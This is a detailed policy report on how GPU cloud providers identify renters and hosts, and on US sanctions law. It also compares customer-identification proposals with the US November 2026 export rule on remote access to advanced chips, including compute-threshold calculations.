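A new Vast.ai customer creates an account, confirms an email address and buys at least $5 of credit, according to a June 2026 copy of the company's guide *Sign up and rent your first GPU*. Customers can pay by card or through the cryptocurrency processors BitPay and Crypto.com. The guide includes no step for uploading an identity document and no separate procedure for eight-GPU machines. It also lists no excluded countries or prohibited uses, but companies normally put those in their terms of service, and a beginner's guide might not describe checks that apply only to suspicious accounts.

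Under its August 2025 privacy policy, RunPod may collect names, email addresses, billing addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, though every customer might not have to supply them all. It may also add information from public records and commercial data providers. Users agree not to submit sensitive information such as government identification numbers when they use the service, which suggests that RunPod doesn't routinely ask renters for passports.

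RunPod's *Billing overview*, in a copy from September 2026, lists cards and cryptocurrency as payment methods, along with invoices for transactions above $5,000. Customers who pay in cryptocurrency must complete any required KYC verification before their first payment. Outside processors handle these payments, so a processor probably does the checking and keeps the documents. Card payments also go through some automatic screening, and RunPod warns that its payment processor may block a card because of the user's risk profile, for instance after disputed transactions.

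RunPod's spending limit caps how much a new customer can rent without contacting anyone. The default is $80 an hour across everything an account runs, according to the October 2026 version of RunPod's billing page. Even eight B300s, which can hold Kimi K3, fit under the limit at about $72 an hour, but two H200 nodes, at $84.64, would exceed it. The limit rises automatically as an account builds up a history, and a customer who needs more sooner has to explain their use case to support staff. The account must also hold enough credit for the first hour, so the $10 that RunPod suggests newcomers can use to try the platform isn't enough to start eight H200s.

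RunPod presents the limit as protection against unexpected charges. The limit restricts large rentals only as a side effect, and a price change can alter which rentals it affects. Eighty dollars an hour would have paid for three eight-H100 nodes at RunPod's July price but pays for only two at its November price.

Under RunPod's terms of service, customers declare that they are not on a US sanctions list, are not acting for anyone who is, and are not in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria or the Ukrainian regions of Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk. *Export Controls and Sanctions Compliance*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reproduces the clause as it stood in July 2026. The clause separately excludes the government of Venezuela. It does not name China, so a customer there would not be excluded because of location alone.

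According to ConductAtlas, RunPod's terms also prohibit illegal use of the site and uploading malware or spam. People whose accounts RunPod has suspended or terminated may not open new ones.

It is less clear what Lambda asks of someone opening an account. The steps in its launch announcement for eight-GPU instances begin when the customer signs in. An October 2024 copy of its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* has answers on credits, team access and closing an account, but they don't show what Lambda asks either. Lambda may ask for no more than RunPod does, or it may review every new customer.

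Some large cloud companies ask for documents. The Chinese provider Alibaba Cloud restricts accounts it has flagged until the customer uploads evidence to its KYC Center. The evidence includes an image of the payment card, with the holder's name and part of the number visible, and the latest monthly statement. Staff review the documents within two business days, so a flagged customer may not get a node the same day.

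The table compares these four companies' requirements for renters.

| Provider | Date of information | Account | Payment | Spending limit | Identity documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | June 2026 | Confirmed email address | Card or cryptocurrency, at least $5 | None mentioned in the sign-up guide | None mentioned in the sign-up guide |
| RunPod | August 2025 (privacy policy), September and October 2026 (billing) | Login with contact details, or a linked account | Card, cryptocurrency or invoice, with credit for the first hour | $80 an hour by default | None mentioned for cards; KYC where required for cryptocurrency |
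| Lambda | October 2024 | Login | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Alibaba Cloud | Undated | Login | Card and other methods | Unclear | Card image and statement if the account is flagged |

Other companies add checks in particular cases. Google's *Verify payment information to continue*, in a copy from February 2025, asks customers to make sure their name and any photo are visible on the documents they upload. Google immediately deletes documents that show a full account number. *Account Verification*, from the server rental company Database Mart, describes required billing information, manual reviews and additional KYC requirements. The company's reasons are payment fraud, abuse of its infrastructure, regulations and the demands of payment companies.

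### Do these rentals require little identification?

Vast.ai and RunPod don't seem to check an identity document before a rental starts. Their instructions for card customers don't mention one, and renting eight GPUs in one machine doesn't trigger an extra step. Large companies can have similar basic requirements. A 2022 AWS agreement required a valid email address and a valid form of payment for an account.

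The claim is misleading if it means that the provider cannot find out who rented the node. An ordinary card payment is traceable to a bank, and the provider may also have a name, a phone number and a list of IP addresses. An investigator with legal powers could often identify the customer from these records, even though the provider never checked a passport.

Published instructions are also imperfect evidence of what providers do. A provider has good reason to keep the details of its fraud checks private, and it may question some customers much more closely than others. A better test would be for individuals and businesses in several countries to open accounts under their own names and record what each provider asks for.

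### Checks on hosts

Marketplaces have stronger reasons to check hosts than renters. A dishonest host could copy customers' data or take a machine offline during a job. A renter who misuses a model but pays the bill mainly harms people outside the platform. Marketplaces also have far more renters than hosts, and many renters spend very little.

Vast.ai's checks depend on the type of host. *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, a Vast.ai page that seems to date from late 2024, says the company collects documents on the identity, ownership and source of funds of its data-centre partners. These partners must hold at least an ISO 27001 certificate, which involves an outside audit of how a company manages information security. They also sign a data processing agreement. For the less expensive tier of "verified hosts", Vast.ai describes manual reliability tests but no identity check, so "verified"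 here seems to mean that the machine works.

RunPod requires KYC of its Community Cloud hosts and has the larger ones also sign a provider agreement and a service-level agreement. It checks its Secure Cloud partners more strictly. Under its 2025 requirements, RunPod investigates a new partner's business health and past performance before accepting it. The partner must have at least 100 kilowatts of GPU servers and keep them in a locked rack or cage, with a log of everyone who enters the area. It must also meet at least one of three recognised security standards.

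A marketplace may hold a file on a data centre's owners but only an email address and a payment record for the person using the centre's machines. Renters may not benefit from the file, since Vast.ai generally shows them only the provider's location.

### What sanctions law requires

US sanctions law forbids American companies to do business with people and organisations on certain government lists, most of which the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains. It also forbids most business with embargoed countries and regions. RunPod is headquartered in the United States, and a Vast.ai representative described that company as a Delaware corporation in a fast.ai forum thread titled *Vast.ai*. Both therefore have to follow these rules, even if the server is in another country.

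A company can break sanctions and export controls without meaning to. Most of them impose strict liability, according to a 2026 legal advisory on Mondaq, so the government doesn't have to prove that the company knew it was breaking the law. The civil penalty can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a four-hour session costing $184, that maximum is about 2,000 times the bill. Criminal penalties include up to 20 years in prison, but prosecutors generally pursue only the worst cases. Actual penalties also depend on what the company knew and intended.

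A provider therefore has a strong reason to check its customers against the sanctions lists. Sanctions law forbids it to serve certain people but sets no general procedure for identifying every customer. Unlike banks, US cloud providers have no separate general duty to identify their customers, although the government has proposed one.

Screening software compares a customer's name with those on a list and allows for different spellings. A common name can match by accident, so staff may need a date of birth or an address to tell two people apart. A provider that has only an email address may have no name to screen. An IP address gives an approximate location, which the provider can compare with the list of embargoed places. RunPod includes IP addresses and general location among the data it collects automatically, but that doesn't show whether it uses them to check for embargoed places.

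The declaration in RunPod's terms gives the company grounds to close the account of a customer who lied. Under the *Sanctions and Export Control Compliance Policy* of GMI Cloud, a neocloud, customers promise to keep their staff and contractors away from software and data that would require an export licence, unless GMI Cloud has agreed in writing. Such promises cost the provider almost nothing to collect, but under strict liability a customer's false promise would not by itself protect the provider from a penalty.

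Hosts may also be at risk. The Mondaq advisory warns data-centre operators, including those outside the United States, that they may be liable if sanctioned users reach restricted GPUs in their buildings, even indirectly through a tenant. It suggests they find out who owns and uses the GPUs. A host on a marketplace would find this difficult because the platform manages the customer accounts, so the host largely has to trust the platform's screening.

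### What a provider can see during a rental

A provider needs some information about a rental just to charge for it. RunPod bills by the second, so it has to record which GPUs an account used and when it started and stopped them. Vast.ai's hosts can charge for data transfer, so someone has to measure how much each machine sends and receives. NVIDIA collects similar figures for Cloud Functions, a service that runs customers' programs on GPUs, including how many times a program runs and how long it uses a GPU.

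Network records can give a fairly good idea of what kind of work a node is doing. Downloading DeepSeek-R1 brings in about 690 GB. After that, a fully loaded node processing 7,856 tokens per second, at roughly four bytes per token, handles only about 2.7 GB of prompts and answers a day, excluding network overhead. A large download followed by much lighter traffic fits somebody running an open model, although it could also be somebody processing a large dataset.

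Some providers can also see where the data comes from. Google Cloud's 2019 *Service Specific Terms* let Google log the source and destination IP addresses of traffic on its rented servers, as well as DNS lookups, the requests that turn a website's name into an address. If a provider's log shows a lookup for Hugging Face just before a 690 GB download, the customer has probably fetched a large model.

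GPUs draw much less power while they wait for a download, so power use shows how hard they are working. But a node that summarises medical records can have the same power use and traffic as one that writes fraudulent emails. The provider would have to read the text to tell them apart.

A provider normally can't see what a customer is running just by watching the network. Vast.ai's *Security FAQ* states that connections to its machines are encrypted, so an observer can see the size and timing of messages but not their contents. However, rentals on Vast.ai and RunPod run in containers, which share the host's operating system, so the server's administrator could list the programs running in them. The command that starts vLLM includes the model's name, which would reveal the model the customer was using. With more effort, the administrator could also read prompts and answers from memory.

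According to a July 2026 version of RunPod's security page, hosts may not inspect customers' data or analyse their usage patterns, and RunPod immediately removes any that do. The rule protects honest customers' privacy, but it also means a host who suspects misuse isn't supposed to investigate it.

Confidential computing prevents the host from reading any of the text. The AI company Cohere uses it for a service described in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*. The host would still know how long the server ran and could measure its power and traffic.

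A provider can, however, look at a customer's public website like any other visitor. GPUhub, another GPU provider, monitors the public content of some customers' services and cooperates with the police and telecommunications regulators. If it finds illegal content, it suspends the account immediately.

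## Customer-identification proposals for cloud computing

Since 2021, researchers and governments have proposed several rules that would require cloud companies to identify their customers. Some would apply only to customers who use enough computing power to train one of the most advanced AI models, which is far more than a single eight-GPU server can supply. Others have no minimum and could cover someone who rents eight GPUs for an afternoon.

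### Checks on customers who train frontier models

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) argued that the US government should know who was training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, so that it could deal with dangerous ones early. The paper also raised concerns about a gap in US export rules, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China but still let Chinese companies rent the same chips over the internet.

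They preferred checks on customers to a ban on renting to China because a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any time, whereas nobody can take back an exported chip or control its use.

The scheme would count the arithmetic operations a customer's GPUs perform. Providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate the total without looking at the customer's data. When a customer approached a set threshold, the provider would have to identify the company, its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it). The details could include home addresses, dates of birth and government ID numbers. The provider would also ask what the computing power was for and report customers who fit a "high-risk" profile, for example because the source of their money was unclear.

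Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of computation OpenAI had used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Only a handful of models had needed that much, and the paperwork would be a small burden for a customer spending $50 million. The government would review the threshold regularly. It could lower the threshold if better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computation, or raise it if defences against misuse improved.

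A customer could try to stay below the threshold by splitting a project between several accounts or providers. Bank customers have split transactions to avoid a US rule that makes banks report any above $10,000, and doing so is now a crime. Egan and Heim wanted providers to look for customers with several accounts and to share information with one another.

California's legislature passed a bill with a similar approach, SB 1047, in August 2024. Its customer checks applied to operators of computing clusters with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s working at 16-bit precision. The bill defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Training such a model further, known as fine-tuning, produced a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. If a customer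 used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, email address and phone number. It would also have needed a way to shut down the customer's models quickly.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and said that smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. SB 53, the frontier AI law that California adopted a year later, doesn't include the customer checks.

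### How long one node would take to reach a threshold

An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Training jobs often achieve around 40% of the maximum, because the GPUs spend time waiting for data and for each other. Eight H100s would then perform

8 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

At that speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 32 billion seconds, or 1,000 years. The table lists the time and rental cost for several amounts of training, based on the same speed and Lambda's October price of $31.92 an hour.

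| Amount of training | Operations | Time on eight H100s | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's threshold for a new model | 10²⁶ | 1,000 years | $280 million |
| SB 1047's threshold for fine-tuning | 3 × 10²⁵ | 300 years | $84 million |
| GPT-4, as estimated by the research group Epoch AI | about 2 × 10²⁵ | 200 years | $56 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33 years | $9 million |

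The DeepSeek-V3 figure follows a common rule of thumb that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's own count of 2.788 million GPU-hours equals about 40 years on eight GPUs, so the estimate is about right.

Eight of the newer B200 chips are a little more than twice as fast as eight H100s but would still take over 400 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Finishing in 100 days would require about 29,000 H100s.

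DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a sixth of the computation used for GPT-4 and a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold. DeepSeek could therefore have trained it on rented American servers without coming near either limit, yet people find the model useful enough to rent eight GPUs to run it.

### Why training thresholds miss inference

Running a finished model, known as inference, takes far less computation than training one. DeepSeek-R1 needs about 74 billion operations per token, or roughly two for each active parameter. At the full-load rate of 7,856 tokens per second, a node of eight H200s would process about 20 billion tokens in 30 days, using around 1.5 × 10²¹ operations. It would take more than 5,000 years to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. This estimate leaves out part of the work of comparing tokens with earlier ones, but including it wouldn't bring one node close to the threshold.

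Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much. Eight H100s perform about 4.6 × 10¹⁹ operations in a four-hour session at 40% of their maximum speed. A threshold low enough to cover that session would also cover a student who trained a small model on a single H100 for 32 hours. Total operations depend on how many GPUs someone rents and for how long, and are weak evidence of which model they are running.

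Egan and Heim deliberately left inference out. They acknowledged that some less advanced models already raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons or cyberattacks, but argued that monitoring everyone who used them would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. They preferred other safeguards for those risks. Excluding inference was easier to accept in 2023, when the best open-weight models were much weaker than today's.

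*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) covers a wider range of tasks for cloud companies. A provider can secure its infrastructure against theft and attack, keep records of who uses it, verify what customers say about their work, and enforce rules by suspending customers who break them. For someone renting a node to run an open model, record keeping would probably matter most, because it lets investigators find out later who was using the machine.

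Verification is harder. *Governing Through the Cloud* discusses how a provider could estimate how much computation a customer uses and tell large-scale training from inference, mostly from information it already has. This would help enforce a training threshold but be less useful against misuse of a finished model.

### The US proposal of January 2024

The US government has proposed an identification rule with no computing threshold. The proposal began as a response to foreign hackers, who often rent American servers briefly and move to new ones before investigators can obtain any records. On 19 January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules for identifying foreign cloud customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended the plan to foreign companies that resell American cloud services and added a reporting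 requirement for the training of large AI models.

*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, would apply to any US person or company that offers infrastructure as a service. It defines this as processing, storage or other basic computing resources on which customers can run software of their choice. The definition includes free trials and physical servers rented to a single customer, so an eight-GPU node qualifies. The rule sets no minimum price, rental period or number of GPUs.

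Each provider would write its own customer identification programme. Suppose a researcher in Lisbon wants to rent eight H200s from RunPod for an afternoon. Before opening her account, RunPod would have to obtain:

- her full legal name
- her address and the place from which she will use the server
- her means and source of payment, such as a card number or cryptocurrency wallet
- her email address and telephone number
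- the IP addresses she uses to access or manage the account, which it would continue to log with dates and times

RunPod would then have to verify her identity, with documents, by other means or both, until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who she was. For customers it couldn't verify, its programme would have to specify when to refuse an account, when to allow limited use while the checks continued, and when to close the account. RunPod would keep the records for at least two years after she last used the account or closed it.

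If the customer were a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners. These include anyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or has substantial control over it.

RunPod's privacy policy already covers most of this information, so the main change for its customers would be identity verification. They wouldn't necessarily have to show a passport, because the Bureau of Industry and Security let providers choose their own methods, depending on their size, services and risks. After comments on a 2021 notice, the Bureau also decided not to require national identification numbers, which it considered too burdensome and unnecessary for verifying identity.

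The definition of a foreign customer excludes US persons, who are US citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, and anyone located in the United States. An American living in Lisbon would therefore be exempt from the full checks, as would a Portuguese visitor to New York. However, providers would have to make reasonable efforts to establish the identity of anyone who claimed to be a US person, so American renters would probably have to answer some questions too.

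The Commerce Department could exempt a provider that had a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse, including checks for warning signs such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity. The Department could also exempt particular types of account, which in theory could include small rentals, if it first found that those accounts followed good security practices. It decided against a general exemption for small companies because hackers could use their servers as well.

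The proposal would also let the Department restrict accounts from a particular country or foreign person if it found a pattern of cyberattacks from American servers. These restrictions could last up to a year at a time, with extensions, and would have no computing threshold either.

### Separate reports on training

A provider would have 15 days to notify the Commerce Department after learning that a foreign customer's rental had resulted in, or could result in, the training of a large AI model that might help with cyberattacks. The provider couldn't avoid this duty by ignoring obvious signs. The report would include the customer's identity, the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the measures protecting the model's weights.

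The Department left the technical threshold for these reports to later rules. Executive Order 14110 had set a temporary threshold of 10²⁶ operations on a cluster with a capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. An eight-H100 node has less than a ten-thousandth of that capacity.

The proposal defines training as any process in which a model learns from data, so it includes fine-tuning but not inference. If the researcher in Lisbon only ran DeepSeek-R1, RunPod would have to identify her but wouldn't have to file a training report. If she fine-tuned a model, whether RunPod had to report it would depend on the later rules. A threshold based on the number of operations would almost certainly exclude her, but one based on the model's size or abilities might not.

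### Resellers and marketplaces

Investigators may struggle to identify a customer who rents an American server through a foreign reseller. Suppose a company in Singapore rents nodes from Lambda and rents them to its own customers by the hour. Under the proposal, Lambda would have to make sure the company identified foreign customers to the same standard, and give the Commerce Department a copy of the company's identification programme within ten days of a request. Lambda would have to end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that the reseller had failed to fix a problem with its checks.

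American resellers count as providers and would have to identify their own foreign customers. They could adopt the identification programme of the company whose servers they resell, if that company agreed.

The proposal doesn't mention marketplaces, but a US platform such as Vast.ai would probably count as a provider. Vast.ai opens the customer's account, takes the payment and gives access to servers where the customer can run any software. The Bureau of Industry and Security says its definition includes services in which the customer contracts with a third party for access to hardware, which describes Vast.ai fairly well.

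Vast.ai could argue that the hosts offer the servers and that it only connects them with renters. It also doesn't clearly fit the definition of a reseller, because a reseller has an account with the provider whose services it sells, whereas Vast.ai's hosts have accounts with Vast.ai. If the hosts were the providers, the rule would be hard to comply with, because an American with one server in a data centre would have to identify foreign renters whose details the platform has but the host may not.

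The proposal also doesn't settle how the identification duty applies to marketplace hosts outside the United States. The duty covers services that an American owns or that operate within the United States. If a Polish host rents out a server in Warsaw through Vast.ai, the server meets neither condition, but the service that Vast.ai sells might. A final rule meant to cover marketplaces would need to specify whether the conditions apply to the host's server or to the marketplace's service.

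The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud providers, data centres and web hosts, made a related complaint that the proposed definition of a provider ignores which companies have access to customer information.

### Status in December 2026

The rule is most likely still a proposal, which American providers have no duty to follow. In May 2026, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, listed it as not yet enacted, though the entry relied on a copy of the rule from March 2025.

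The plan for training reports also lost some of its legal basis when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. He left in place his own 2021 order, so the Commerce Department could still finish the identification rule without the reports.

The government has since turned to export controls. In November 2026, it issued a rule on remote access to chips that also involves some customer checks, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule amends the export regulations rather than completing the 2024 proposal. Congress hasn't passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the government clearer authority over such access, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

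### India's rules for cloud customers

India already requires cloud companies to identify their customers, with no threshold. CERT-In, the government's computer emergency response team, issued directions in April 2022 that apply to data centres, cloud companies, and providers of virtual private servers and virtual private networks (VPNs). These companies must record customers' validated names, addresses and contact numbers, along with their email and IP addresses, dates of hire and ownership. They must also record why the customer wants the service, which the US proposal wouldn't require for an ordinary rental. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves.

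The directions cover both Indian and foreign customers, whether they rent a cheap web server or eight GPUs. According to CERT-In's published guidance, they also apply to foreign companies that serve users in India. If so, Vast.ai would have to collect these details from a customer in Mumbai. The email confirmation and payment described in its sign-up guide don't seem to be enough.

ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from India in 2022 rather than keep the required records on their users. VPN companies sell privacy, so they had more to lose by complying than a GPU provider would.

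The table compares the proposals with India's directions.

| Rule or proposal | Customers covered | Minimum computing power | Covers one node running an open model? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim | Those training frontier models | About the amount used for GPT-4 | No | Research proposal |
| SB 1047 | Those with enough computing power to train a covered model | More than 10²⁶ operations for a new model | No | Vetoed in 2024 |
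| US proposal, identification | Foreign customers | None | Yes, if the renter is foreign | Proposed in 2024, not final |
| US proposal, training reports | Foreign customers training certain large models | Left to later rules | No | Proposed in 2024, not final |
| CERT-In directions | All customers | None | Yes | In force since 2022 |

### Objections to the US proposal

The Commerce Department received 21 comments on its 2021 notice and responded to them in the 2024 proposal. It would normally answer later comments, including those of the Internet Infrastructure Coalition, in a final rule, but the proposal already addresses several of the points they raise.

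The Coalition's broadest complaint is that the rule would cover far too many services. It argues that the definition could extend to blogging platforms and cloud storage, and that anyone starting a blog might have to go through an identity check. The Department chose a broad definition because hackers use many kinds of service, and it explicitly included content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their visitors. The definition requires that customers be able to run their own software on a service, and the Coalition makes a fair point that they can't really do so on these networks. But a narrower definition would still include GPU rentals, because customers rent GPUs to run their own software.

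A more relevant objection for small rentals is that providers can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them. The Department answered that providers would have to verify only foreign customers and could design their own procedures. It also asked the public whether the required information would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones, so it evidently wasn't sure. A billing address and an IP address give some indication, but a mistake could cost the provider $250,000 or more in civil penalties, so it would have good reason to ask everyone for proof. The Coalition is probably right that many Americans would go through the same checks.

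The two sides also disagree about the cost. The Department expects each check to take an employee 20 minutes, which the Internet Infrastructure Coalition puts at $39. The Coalition contrasts this with a 2022 survey in which banks reported that a single customer review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days. The survey came from Fenergo, which sells software for such reviews, and bank reviews can involve companies with complicated ownership. Checking one researcher's identity should be much cheaper, but the Department's estimate could still be too low for difficult cases, such as a foreign company owned by other companies.

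The Department's estimate of the total cost ranges from $270,672 to $171.7 million a year. Much of the uncertainty comes from the number of businesses that would have to comply. The low figure is based on about 25 providers and the high one on 1,837 companies, including every telecommunications reseller in the United States. The Department acknowledged that most of those resellers probably don't sell cloud services.

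The Internet Infrastructure Coalition also argues that nobody has shown the checks would work. It quotes a 2023 report by the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, whose members are industry executives. The committee concluded that identity checks on foreign customers were unlikely to reduce abuse and could cause friction with American allies. Some commenters in 2021 had also warned that skilled hackers would get around the checks.

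The Department replied that cyberattacks are expensive and that investigators need to know who is behind them. It admitted that it lacked the data to calculate the rule's benefits, but said the executive orders required it to propose something anyway. This is a weak answer, because the cost of cyberattacks doesn't show how many of them identity checks would prevent. The committee's conclusion isn't decisive either, because it was about hackers using American infrastructure, and a person who rents a node to run an open model may have less experience hiding their identity.

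Some commenters in 2021 worried that restrictions on foreign customers would drive business abroad. The Department promised to consider the effect on American companies before restricting customers from a particular country or blocking a particular person. It made no similar promise about the identity checks, although it tried to keep them flexible. A foreign renter who needs only one node might be able to switch fairly easily to a provider outside the United States that has the right GPUs available.

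The Coalition also questions the proposal's legal basis, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president restrict dealings with foreigners during a national emergency. It doubts that the Act allows the government to regulate transactions between Americans, which the rule would affect if providers had to check every customer. It also objects that the Department could set the technical threshold for training reports without asking for public comments.

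Finally, the Coalition wants providers to be able to rely on what customers tell them about their AI models when deciding whether to file a training report. This would save providers from inspecting customers' work, but a dishonest customer could lie. Egan and Heim recognised this problem and suggested that providers compare a customer's stated purpose with the number of GPUs, how they are connected and how long they run. A customer who claimed to be running a chatbot but ordered 20,000 tightly connected GPUs for three months would stand out, whereas one who rented a single node for an afternoon would not.

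## Export rules on remote access to chips

US export controls on AI chips originally dealt with hardware, so a Chinese company could rent the chips it wasn't allowed to buy, a gap Egan and Heim had pointed out. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs these controls, had advised that they didn't cover providing computing capacity. As WilmerHale explains, BIS reasoned that the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology.

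In October 2023, BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips sent to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China or Macau. BIS didn't make clear whether the rule covered chips whose computing power a Chinese company would only rent. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American chips as companies built data centres there to sell computing power to China. Some of the chips probably also went on to China illegally.

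### Two steps in January 2026

On 12 January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would expand the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the export rules, to let the government restrict foreign adversaries' use of American technology, including AI chips, through cloud services. BIS had argued for the bill, but the Senate hasn't passed it, and WilmerHale confirmed on 18 November that it had not become law. Bills lapse at the end of each two-year Congress, so if the Senate doesn't act by early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

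Three days after the House vote, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell certain advanced chips to China and Macau. BIS used to presume that it would refuse license applications for these sales, but it now considers each one on its merits. Under one of the conditions listed in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.

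Another condition is that the company receiving the chips must use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to stop unauthorised parties from using them over the internet. A Chinese cloud company that buys chips under such a licence and rents them out must therefore screen its own customers. The condition includes no minimum rental, so it would apply to a single node. It covers only chips sold under these licences and does not affect someone renting a node in Texas or Warsaw.

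### The November 2026 rule

BIS announced a much broader rule on 16 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which means that it took effect on publication, on 19 November, while BIS accepts public comments until 19 January 2027. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that it aims to stop certain foreign companies from getting around the chip controls by renting. (The rule uses the term "Super Intelligence", or SI, for what most people call AI, because of a recent executive order.)

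The new section of the export regulations, § 744.24, requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to some foreign data centres. A supplier needs the licence if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to covered companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that China here includes Hong Kong.

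Suppose a manufacturer wants to ship 50 H200 nodes to a data centre in Frankfurt that it knows already rents 150 such nodes to a Chinese AI company. The manufacturer needs a licence because the 150 rented nodes exceed what the rule allows without one. Read literally, the rule requires the licence even if all 50 new nodes are for German customers, because the test concerns the data centre and not the particular machines. BIS will consider applications case by case.

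The licence requirement can also arise after the hardware has arrived. If the data centre had no Chinese customers when it bought its servers and later rented 150 of them to a Chinese company, BIS would treat the change of use as a "transfer (in-country)", and the data centre would need a licence although the servers hadn't moved. According to WilmerHale, the duty falls on whoever has the hardware, even if they played no part in importing it.

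The rule still applies when a covered company rents through an intermediary. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it also covers data centres whose customers are from other countries but train models for covered companies or provide models to them. A Singaporean company that ran Kimi K3 on rented nodes and sold access to a company in Shanghai would therefore be using the nodes for a covered company. Unlike the training thresholds discussed earlier, this control doesn't exempt inference, and BIS mentions both training and running advanced models among its concerns.

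The main exception is for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software an online shop uses to suggest products. The supplier has to report the arrangement. The system isn't allowed to generate new content, so the exception doesn't cover running a language model as a chatbot.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are used for. Recipients with a US headquarters or a US parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments each month. Renters would notice this requirement only if it made new GPUs scarcer or more expensive in those countries.

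### How many nodes reach the threshold

The threshold is 12 million "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is the export rules' measure of a chip's computing power. It multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. For an H100 working on 16-bit numbers, the score is

989.5 × 16 = 15,832.

With 8-bit numbers it performs twice as many operations, but each counts half as much, so the score is the same. Aggregate TPP is simply the sum for all the chips in a group. A node of eight H100s has

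8 × 15,832 = 126,656,

and 12,000,000 ÷ 126,656 is about 94.7. It therefore takes 95 nodes to cross the line.

The table uses approximate scores that National Law Review derived from the manufacturers' performance claims. The last column shows the cost of that many nodes at RunPod's November prices.

| GPU | TPP per GPU | TPP per node of eight | One node as a share of the threshold | Nodes needed to exceed it | Price of that many nodes per hour |
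|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 126,656 | 1.1% | 95 | $3,336 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 126,656 | 1.1% | 95 | $4,020 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 288,000 | 2.4% | 42 | $2,685 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 432,000 | 3.6% | 28 | about $2,000 |

Ninety-five H200 nodes would cost about $2.9 million for 30 days, far more than RunPod's default spending limit allows.

TPP leaves out memory, so it is a poor guide to which models a node can run. The H100 and H200 have the same score, but eight H200s can hold full-size DeepSeek-V3 and eight H100s can't.

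The length of a rental doesn't seem to matter, unlike under the training thresholds, because aggregate TPP measures how much computing power a customer can use at once. A single node has an aggregate TPP of 126,656 even if it runs for ten years, and 95 nodes would presumably exceed the threshold even if a company rented them for only a weekend.

The new limit is low compared with that of the AI Diffusion Rule, a set of worldwide chip controls from January 2025 that BIS never enforced and has now formally withdrawn. That rule would have let each customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. However, its limit applied to chips shipped to a customer, while the new one applies to computing power that covered companies can use remotely.

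### Counting each customer or all of them

Lawyers disagree about whether the 12 million limit applies to each covered company separately or to all of them combined. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the limit applies to the computing power that a data centre provides to "a" covered company, which suggests a separate count for each. WilmerHale says the limit counts the access that covered "companies" receive, which suggests a combined total. BIS uses both the singular and the plural in its introduction. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) concludes that the rule doesn't clearly settle the question.

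If a data centre in Frankfurt rents 60 H200 nodes to one Chinese company and 40 to another, unrelated one, each customer is well below the threshold. Together they have 100 nodes, or 12.7 million TPP, which is above it.

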